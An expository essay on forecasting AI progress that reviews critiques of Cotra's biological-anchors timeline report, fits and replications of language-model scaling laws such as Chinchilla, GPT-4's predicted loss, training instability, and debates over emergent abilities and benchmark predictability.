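Cotra's best-known critic, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, also focused mainly on the compute required. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents an imaginary argument that begins in 1988 with Moravec predicting human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky objects that a brain and a computer use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. He argues that the amount a machine needs depends on the method, which nobody knows until they are close to building it.

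Alexander illustrates the worry with a Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so the scientist measures its diameter, extends the historical growth in the size of ships, and finds the year when a ship will be as big as the Moon. The forecast fails even if the trend is real and the arithmetic is correct, because ships' size was not what prevented them from traveling through space.

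Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's dates were too late. If existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find a better method before then. Alexander replies that no such method had replaced deep learning by early 2026. Existing methods instead advanced faster than Cotra expected. He grants that Yudkowsky was still right to expect an earlier date, since either a better method or faster progress with existing ones would have led to one.

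Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran Open Philanthropy, defended the method more modestly in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He valued the anchors for limiting the plausible range of dates. On that reading, an early arrival of AI would not refute them. But Cotra had considered treating the single huge training run as an upper bound and chose to use it as a central estimate. A bound that allows any earlier date would also have been much less useful to people deciding how urgently to act.

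The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the model was an elaborate restatement of Moore's law, because if computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, any amount of it becomes affordable, even the amount attributed to evolution. Alexander answers that a forecast can depend on a background assumption and still help calculate the date. In practice, cheaper hardware explains only a small part of recent growth in training compute. Epoch AI found that each year spending grew about 2.5-fold while hardware became 35% to 60% more cost-effective.

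Nostalgebraist also complained briefly that the algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the most accurate criticism of the growth rates made at the time.

### Alexander's defence and the reply to it

In 2022, Alexander gave the report only faint praise, saying that it had changed his views by more than "literally zero". He accepted that natural and engineered systems usually differ in efficiency by no more than a few orders of magnitude, and that compute drives progress fairly reliably. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025) took a similar position, calling the method the worst way to forecast AI except for all the others. The commenter admitted that the assumption about efficiency had thin support, which came from an eight-page document with few comparisons. More examples, and a check that the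 gap between natural and engineered systems stays constant over time, would make the assumption more convincing.

By 2026 Alexander viewed the forecast more favourably. Cotra had correctly expected AI to improve mainly through more compute. He thought the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out, so keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the answer.

A critic of this defence replied that the chance of errors cancelling out does not justify including bad estimates. Multiplying rough guesses works well when each is off by a factor of two or so. Five independent errors of that size typically combine into an error of less than fivefold, because some are too high and others too low. But one guess with no connection to reality can make the result badly wrong, and averaging it with others of the same kind does not help. The critic argued that if computation by nematodes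 has no bearing on how hard it is to build a mind, the reasoning that produced that anchor may have produced the others too.

The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that no new method had arrived. From 2024, AI companies improved their models partly by letting them calculate for longer before answering, which Cotra had not modelled. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had typically used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander regards the change as real but too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. He may be right about its size so far, but it has made training compute alone a poorer measure of what a model can do.

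Some readers suspected that Cotra had settled on an answer first and fitted the inputs to it. A median thirty years away was a respectable forecast in 2020, and with so many uncertain inputs, an analyst might have adjusted another one if the first result had looked absurd. When Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022, she made several changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander doubts the suspicion because hardly any other research on algorithmic progress existed when Cotra wrote. She had also told readers how weak the estimate was, and she announced the draft with a warning that its numbers were "very much in flux".

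### One bad input, or two

The forecast's growth rates were wrong because Cotra took a rate from one narrow study, reduced it, and applied it to a field where progress was much faster. Better data later fixed this, so this part of the miss came from the input, not from extrapolation. Neither chaos nor the fact that nobody can read a trained network's parameters contributed to it.

Nobody had measured how a model's training compute relates to its ability to transform an economy, so the forecast relied on anchors for the required compute, and these ranged over 17 orders of magnitude. Compute would take 31 years to grow across that range at 3.6-fold a year, but under 17 at 10.7-fold. Even the shorter period is too long to identify a particular decade, and Crox's calculation suggests that the choice of requirement affected the date at least as much as all the growth rates together. Yudkowsky's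 objection therefore still holds with the better data, though it gives no reason to expect a later date rather than an earlier one.

Replacing Cotra's rates with the measured ones also creates a new extrapolation, which could fail as OpenAI's did. If the cost of the largest training run grew 2.5-fold a year from $400 million in 2025, a single run would cost about $240 billion in 2032, twelve years after Cotra's forecast. Crox doubted that companies could keep up the present pace much beyond 2030 unless their systems already looked very close to doing most human work.

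## Training loss of language models

Unlike Cotra, developers of language models can measure what they forecast, the average error a model makes when it predicts text. They can't explain in detail how a trained model reaches its predictions, and a tiny change in training can lead to a different result. Yet the average error falls so regularly as compute grows that companies forecast it before they pay for a large model. This is the strongest case for extrapolating the performance of a poorly understood system.

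### What loss measures

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. If it assigned probability p to the token that followed, its loss on that token is −ln p. Suppose the text is "The kettle is boiling over", and the model is given the first two words. It assigns "is" a probability of 1/2, then "boiling" 1/10 and "over" 1/50. Its losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, which average 2.30.

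Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. An average loss of about 2.3 gives a perplexity of 10, which means the model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Loss cannot fall to zero on ordinary text because the same words can be continued in more than one way. After "the kettle was", for example, the next word could be "boiling" or "whistling".

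Training starts from random parameters. The training program measures the loss on a batch of text, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. Developers then measure the loss on text kept out of training.

Joel Hestness and colleagues stated their main claim in the title of a 2017 paper, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. The network's shape, such as its number of layers, mattered little within a wide range. For a fixed amount of compute, they recommended training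 a very large model on relatively little text.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues reversed that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They concluded that developers should double the amount of text every time they double the size of the model. To test this, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as an earlier one, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on four times as much text, and did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

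The regular decline in loss held up, but the recommendation that Kaplan and colleagues drew from it did not. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) reports that later researchers traced discrepancies between scaling laws to details such as how each team counted FLOP and whether it adjusted its training settings for each model size.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

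L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the penalties for having a finite model and finite text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. The loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are about equal, this power is about 1/2, and the model and its training text should grow at the same rate.

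The paper's source files contain more precise constants, including E = 1.6934, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these, a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens should have a loss of

1.693 + 0.360 + 0.477 = 2.531.

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 = 1.921.

Chinchilla used about 4,900 times as much compute as the small model would, but its predicted loss is only 24% lower. This corresponds to a drop in perplexity from about 12.6 to 6.8.

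### A second set of constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* by reconstructing 240 of the original results from a published chart. The position of each dot gave a model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss to within about 0.01. They fitted the same formula to these results and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

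The table compares the two fits at 20 tokens per parameter, using Hoffmann's more precise constants. The 7-trillion-parameter model is hypothetical.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, original constants | Loss, replicated constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.750 | 1.848 |
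| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The two fits agree almost perfectly for the small model. They diverge as the model grows, mainly because they have different values of E, the lower limit on loss, which nobody can observe directly. A model with about 54 times Chinchilla's compute would reach a loss of 1.817 under the original constants, but no model could get below that figure under the replicated ones. The standard error of the replicated E is 0.03, which is as much as unlimited size and text could still reduce the 7-trillion-parameter model's loss.

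Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two mistakes. First, the published constants were rounded too heavily. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 adds about 13% to the penalty for finite text in a typical case, and rounding all the constants raises the small model's predicted loss from 2.53 to 2.58. Second, the program that fitted the constants stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. Hoffmann's team confirmed this.

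The early stop also explained a suspiciously narrow margin of error. The team had put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. That precision would have required about 600,000 training runs, and they had probably done fewer than 500.

The practical advice did not depend on this fit. The original constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but two other methods in the same paper gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The replicated constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found the recommended ratio fairly robust to the known discrepancies.

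### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Such forecasts matter most to companies that can afford only one attempt at a very large model. A passage quoted in Willison (2023) describes scaling laws as precise predictors of "coarse-but-useful measures" of capability. These laws let research teams propose projects costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that the results will be useful.

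OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known example. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, each with no more than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and fitted their losses with

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is compute, b is negative and c is the loss that compute cannot remove. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI reported that the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy.

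OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short Python programs, using a set of problems called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that the average pass rate approximately followed

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k),

where α and k are positive constants unrelated to those in the Chinchilla formula. The left side has the same form as loss, since it averages the negative logarithm of a probability. If it were 4 for a small model, the typical pass rate would be e^(−4), or about 2%. With k = 0.3, a thousand times the compute would reduce it to 0.5 and raise the typical pass rate to about 60%. (These figures are only an illustration, as the report does not give the fitted constants.)

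OpenAI based this forecast on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Very low pass rates are hard to measure, so it used only problems that every model in the comparison could solve at least once, given enough attempts. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. Its predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

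A test called Hindsight Neglect shows how a trend can mislead. The model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. Someone who pays $100 for a 5% chance of $200 has made a bad bet, even if they win. But the worked examples in the prompt include only good bets that paid off and bad bets that lost, so a model can learn to judge by the result instead of the odds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally started near random guessing, then fell below it at around 10^22 FLOP of training compute. GPT-4 reversed this decline, so extending the trend would have wrongly predicted that it would do badly. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

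Outsiders could not check these forecasts properly. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, data or compute, and it chose which predictions to publish.

### A forecast outsiders can check

Marin, a project that develops language models in public, has since provided a better test with a series of models called Delphi. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens using 10^23 FLOP. According to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin's notes for a smaller model in the series, the project registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the largest model's training run and was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

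An error of 0.2% can sound more impressive than it is, because loss changes slowly as compute grows. Under the replicated Chinchilla constants, a 300-fold increase in compute, to 10^23 FLOP, lowers the loss by about 16%. The comparison is rough because Marin used different text, but it suggests that the forecast error was about 1% of the change in loss, which is still excellent.

Mlodozeniec and Frei give a reason for caution about longer extrapolations. They fitted the Chinchilla formula by the usual method to four real sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's and Delphi's. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same data at least as well and extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in one set and up to 146 in another.

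Some of this disagreement came from poor fitting. The usual program searches from many starting points and keeps the best answer it finds, but this method doesn't show whether a better one exists. Its answers were between 2% and 180% worse than the best possible on a measure of fitting error. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were guaranteed to be within 1% of the best fit, yet implied amounts of compute that differed 75-fold.

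Marin's success is compatible with this because the curves are so flat. At 7 trillion parameters, the replicated constants imply that doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 0.2%, so two curves can give nearly the same loss for a planned model but very different amounts of compute for a chosen loss. The loss is easier to forecast, and it is the figure a company needs when deciding whether to train a model. Predicting when a certain loss will be reached requires an estimate of the compute. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate in the last section, a 14-fold disagreement about the required compute changes the date by about two years, and a 146-fold disagreement changes it by almost four.

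### One binary digit

The training that produces these regular curves is very sensitive to tiny changes. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a small image-recognition network twice with every source of randomness turned off. The only difference between the runs was that they changed one starting parameter by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313.

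The two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.3 points after two passes, and 10.4 after three. But by the end of training, their accuracies were 90.0% and 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different parameter each time. Two of the resulting networks typically disagreed about 10.6% of the test images, while accuracy varied by only about 0.2 points between runs. In a small language model, the same kind of change altered the predictions for 17.7% of words, but perplexity stayed at about 75.5, typically varying by 0.2. These differences were roughly as large as those between networks with completely different random starting parameters.

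Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, looked at when in training such changes matter. They copied a network at some point in training, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. When they altered a single parameter at the start, averaging the parameters of the two trained networks gave a network with a much higher loss than either, which shows that the two had reached different solutions. The same alteration had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of the training.

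This sensitivity may not be chaos in the strict sense, because Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the two networks did not grow exponentially. They worked mostly with image networks, but they also fine-tuned some language models on particular tasks. Longer pre-training sometimes made those language models more sensitive.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about language models. It describes 50 training runs covering five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. Average accuracy was generally consistent among models of the same size, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the largest models were exceptions to the consistency in accuracy. Their loss jumped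 suddenly during training, and their final accuracy was unusual for their size.

### The edge of failure

Training can also fail completely. A common cause is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. If it is too high, each correction overshoots and the loss can grow without limit.

Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped which learning rates make training fail for a tiny two-layer network with 272 parameters. He trained the network with about 17 million pairs of learning rates, one rate for each layer, and coloured a dot for each pair blue if the network learned and red if it failed. He then zoomed in on the boundary about 50 times, doubling the magnification each time.

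The boundary between success and failure had fine patterns over more than ten orders of magnitude, until the computer's arithmetic was no longer precise enough to show them. The cause is similar to that of chaos in the logistic map, since training also applies one rule over and over. The boundaries in these experiments had fractal dimensions between 1.17 and 1.98, where a smooth line has dimension 1 and a filled area has dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) extended the experiment to transformers and found similar boundaries. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that even very simple bumps in the function that training is meant to minimise can create such patterns.

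Nobody could predict from the learning rates alone whether a run near the boundary would succeed. Farther away, a small change in the rates does not affect whether training works. But Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings often lie near the boundary, so developers who want the fastest training have a reason to get close to it.

Developers of large models reduce the risk by working out their settings in advance. Marin, for example, used a fixed recipe to set the model size, amount of text and learning rate from the compute budget, with a lower rate for longer runs. OpenAI said that a large part of the GPT-4 project had gone into methods that behaved predictably at different scales. The regularity is therefore partly an engineering achievement, and one cannot assume that every large network will show it.

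### Why the average stays smooth

Training loss is predictable partly because developers average it over a very large number of tokens. A single token may have a loss of 0.1 or 8, but if losses typically vary by about 3, the average over 256,000 independent tokens has a margin of error of only about 0.006.

Averaging over a large test set does not explain why two very different networks get the same score. The networks that Summers and Dinneen trained were about 90% accurate on 10,000 test images, so each made almost the same number of mistakes, about 1,000. Two networks disagreed on about 1,060 images, so up to 530 of each one's mistakes were on images that the other classified correctly.

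Training probably accounts for much of this. At every step, the program measures the loss and changes the parameters to reduce it. If a disturbance shifts the parameters, the following steps reduce the loss from there. The controller in the pinball section also corrected a chaotic system at every step, but training controls only the loss and doesn't hold the individual parameters to particular values. When a network has many solutions of about the same quality, the loss will be similar whichever one training finds.

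Average loss can hide changes that matter to users. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that two models with the same average loss can have very different losses on individual tokens. Compared with a smaller model, one might be slightly better at everything, while the other is much better at arithmetic and worse at names. A forecaster cannot tell from the average alone which of these changes a larger model will show.

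### Where the power law might come from

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that a model learns many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose the k-th most useful piece matters in proportion to k^(−(α+1)). Once the model has learned the first n pieces, the loss from all the missing ones is roughly

(n + 1)^(−(α+1)) + (n + 2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α.

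This is a power law. According to the theory, the average loss could fall smoothly and predictably even if the model learned each piece suddenly and unpredictably, because each piece makes only a small difference.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan compared learning to drawing a smooth surface through scattered points. Halving the distance between neighbouring points takes twice as many points on a line and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. The error falls as a power of the number of points, with an exponent that shrinks as d grows. This would explain why the exponents for language are small, since text varies in a great many ways.

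Both theories make a power law less surprising, but forecasters still have to measure it. To calculate the exponent in advance, they would have to know how often a model needs each piece of knowledge, or how many dimensions text has. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local description of experiments, not a universal theorem, because the slope can change under different conditions. No theory guarantees that loss will follow the same curve over the next 1,000-fold increase in compute as it did over the last.

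### What would break the law

A shortage of text would end the old trend even if the Chinchilla formula remained correct. If a developer had only 1.4 trillion tokens, the amount used to train Chinchilla, the replicated constants put the minimum penalty for finite text at 0.075. Even an infinitely large model would lower the loss only from 1.974 to 1.892.

The formula also assumes that each token is new. As new text from the web runs short, developers have begun to train on the same text more than once. A few passes may help, but too many passes, or a model too large for its text, eventually raise the loss on new text because the model memorises the training text. In small experiments, stronger safeguards against memorising have made the loss fall steadily again, but along a different curve.

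Unstable training is a more immediate danger to forecasts of loss. When Marin scaled up an existing recipe to a model with 32 billion parameters, training behaved as expected for about 70,000 steps, but the loss jumped suddenly much more often than before. A law fitted to smooth runs cannot predict the final loss of a run that never recovers from such a jump. OpenAI stated this limitation when it wrote that power laws describe the loss of "properly-trained" models.

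Changing the training data changes the constants too. Besiroglu and colleagues cite research in which the best number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality text. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared 255 models trained on three collections of text, using 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP per model. More compute helped more with some academic subjects and varieties of English than with others. If the errors on two kinds of text follow power laws with different exponents, the ratio between them keeps changing as models grow, so a model's advantage on one kind may widen or disappear.

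The forecast depends on the choice of test text. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss on computer code, which is usually easier to predict than ordinary prose because so much of it follows fixed patterns. That loss is therefore not comparable with the figure of about 1.9 that the Chinchilla formula gives for general text. If a forecaster plotted both on one chart, part of the apparent improvement would come from the change of test.

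## Specific abilities of language models

A developer who can forecast a model's loss to within a fraction of a percent still doesn't know whether the model will be able to multiply, unscramble a word or write a working program. Loss is an average over a vast number of tokens, few of which depend on any one of these skills. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether anyone can forecast these skills too, and much of their disagreement comes from how they choose and score the tests.

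### Abilities that appeared suddenly

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, compares versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained in different sizes. The loss fell smoothly as size increased, but accuracy at adding three-digit numbers jumped suddenly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, the 13-billion version 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, 80% of the time. A forecaster who had only the smaller versions would have had no reason to expect this.

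Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until its training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23. A forecaster who applied one family's threshold to the other would have been wrong by a factor of about five.

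Wei and colleagues also noticed that on some tasks the models assigned more and more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed flat. That observation led to a dispute about whether the jumps were real.

### All-or-nothing scoring

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how the models are scored. If a model gets each of a problem's ten independent steps right with probability p, and earns a mark only when all ten are right, its average score is p^10.

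Now suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss per step, −ln p.

| Compute | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 71% | 3% |
| 100 | 84% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 92% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 81% |

As computing power grows, the chance p of getting one step right rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The score for the full ten-step task, p^10, hardly moves over the first tenfold increase in computing power, then rises by 24 points over the third. Yet the two measures contain the same information, because −ln(p^10) is ten times −ln p. OpenAI used this kind of logarithm when it forecast how well GPT-4 would write short programs.

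A small test also hides early progress. A model with a true score of 0.1% will get all 100 problems on a test wrong about nine times out of ten, and so appear to have no ability. When Schaeffer and his colleagues used more arithmetic problems, they found that the smaller GPT-3 models did better than chance. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps disappeared. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

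This explains much of the shape of the curves, but it is less useful for forecasting than it first appears. A sum with one wrong digit is usually useless, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the underlying skill grew gradually. To foresee that jump, a forecaster would have needed to choose the right task in advance and measure the chance of success at each step. Some jumps also remain under gentler scoring. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found abilities that stayed at chance level until a model's loss fell below a threshold, even with a continuous score.

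### The trouble with multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are often no easier to forecast, even though they have no chain of steps. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues explained why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The testing program usually marks a question right if the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability than any other listed answer.

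Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, and a small model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.02 and "Sydney" 0.015. The rest goes to words that aren't among the choices. A larger model gives "Canberra" 0.05 and "Sydney" 0.06. The probability of the correct answer has more than doubled, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how the probability of each wrong answer will change, and the probabilities of wrong answers fluctuate much more from model to model. Across five families of models and twelve benchmarks, the link between compute and performance weakened at each stage of the calculation, from the logarithm of the correct answer's probability to the final score.

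### Luck between training runs

Rosie Zhao and colleagues proposed another explanation in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025). They trained small transformers many times on simple tasks such as counting, changing only the random seed, and tested them on longer sequences than any in the training data. At some sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that had learned a general method and those that had not. As size increased, the share of runs that succeeded changed gradually.

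With only one run at each size, a gradual rise in the chance of learning a skill can look sudden. Suppose many developers each train one model at each of three sizes, and the chances of learning the skill are 20%, 50% and 90%. About 36% of the developers would find the skill only in their largest model, and another 36% would find it in the two larger models but not the smallest. So nearly three quarters would see a sudden jump, half of them between the two larger sizes and half between the two smaller ones.

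Averaging over many training runs would reveal the smooth trend, but no company trains the same frontier model enough times to do this. It is uncertain how much random variation between runs matters outside simple tasks. Zhao and colleagues found evidence that it matters in language models tested on exam questions, but the small models in PolyPythias, described in the last section, usually reached similar average accuracy from different random starts. Random variation probably affects performance on a single difficult skill more than an average over many easier ones.

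### Predicting benchmark scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how common the irregular cases are. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues and checked whether the scores followed

score = a · exp(c · loss) + b,

a form that several teams had found to work well. It described 18 of the tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse as the models improved, changed direction, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

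Gadre and colleagues found that error averaged over tasks closely followed the loss. As in weather and chess, the average was regular even though many of the individual results were not. The average is useful to a company comparing two ways of training a model, but much less useful to someone who wants to know about one dangerous or valuable skill.

The text used to measure loss also affected the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web collections, RedPajama and C4, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models looked better when compared at equal loss on web text, but the C4 models looked better at equal loss on computer code. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research projects had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but followed a clean curve in the other, which had set up the test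 differently. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one project because the losses of that project's models were too close together.

A team at Apple reached a more hopeful conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training runs under controlled conditions, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They predicted scores on twelve benchmarks directly from training compute, C, using

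−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. With four choices, for example, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, so it can describe a slow start followed by rapid gains.

They fitted the constants to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was two percentage points, but it was half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A more flexible formula had an average error of 2.5 points, so the choice of formula mattered little over this range. At the recent growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, compute grows 6.7-fold in about eighteen months.

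Krajewski and colleagues left out any model that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy. Their formula therefore describes how a skill grows once models have some of it. Forecasters can't use it to predict when the first signs of a skill will appear, which was the question Wei and colleagues had raised.

### How far the maths curve reaches

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how far ahead compute can be used to predict a model's success at math problems. They used Pythia, a family of eight models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and had each one attempt problems from the GSM8K benchmark many times. They then tried to predict the largest model's success from versions trained with less compute. The predictions became reliable only when the data included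 a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. Without one, the fitted constants were unstable.

The formula resembles Apple's but adds a constant for error that compute cannot remove. With one attempt per problem, the fitted constant was about 2, which implies that the success rate could never exceed e^(−2), or about 14%, however much compute a developer used.

Apple's models had already passed that limit. The sizes of their prediction errors on GSM8K imply that the larger models solved nearly 60% of the problems, with roughly as much training compute as the largest Pythia model. Some of the gap may come from how the two teams generated answers, but the training text probably explains most of it. Apple's team took a tenth of its text from a collection of worked mathematics, while the Pythia models learned from an older, general collection. The 14% ceiling applied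 to one way of training models, so a forecaster who treated it as a limit on all language models would have been badly wrong.

### Models with equal compute

This spread is normal outside controlled experiments. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered scores for about 7,000 models from many developers. Most had been through post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Models built with similar compute scored very differently, so for each amount of compute, the researchers estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, rather than a typical score.

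With 10^24 FLOP, that upper edge was 83% on a test of following instructions, 56% on a broad test of knowledge and 54% on hard maths problems. The researchers fitted the edge to older models, then checked it against newer ones. It held up well on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below it was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In maths, newer models kept exceeding it, so the score achievable with the same compute rose each year.

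Zhang and colleagues compared old and new models only over the range of compute that both covered. They showed that a relation can stay stable over time, but not that it extends to larger models. Among models without post-training, those with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less. These models were already close to the upper edge on the knowledge test but far below it in maths and in following instructions, where post-training makes more difference.

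| Study | Models | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | From two earlier projects | 46 tasks, including scores near chance | 39% followed a predictable curve |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 130 controlled runs | 12 benchmarks, up to 6.7 times more compute | Average error of 2 points |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | One family of eight sizes | School maths problems | Reliable within about 100 times the compute |
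| Zhang and colleagues | About 7,000, from many developers | Six benchmarks, newer models with similar compute | Upper edge stable on four, rising in maths |

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Lourie and colleagues would classify a task as irregular if small models scored at chance level and larger ones improved quickly. The same task could fit the Apple team's formula well once the team had removed the models that scored at chance. Apple's team also chose well-known benchmarks, controlled the training recipe and extrapolated by less than a factor of ten.

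A company planning its next model is in much the same position as Apple's team. It knows how it will train the model and can train smaller versions first. An outsider forecasting what the best models will do in five years has neither advantage. If compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year, it would grow about 600-fold in that time, well beyond the range at which the maths predictions became reliable, and developers would almost certainly change their training data and methods.

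### Perplexity as a measure of intelligence

In late 2026, the two leading American laboratories publicly disagreed about how much can be learned from a model's loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that laboratories should use loss to compare their progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) says that most AI techniques use intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict a very large body of data. He proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

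Pachocki also published figures that OpenAI had kept secret: the log-perplexity, or average loss, of models that had only been pretrained (trained to predict text). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

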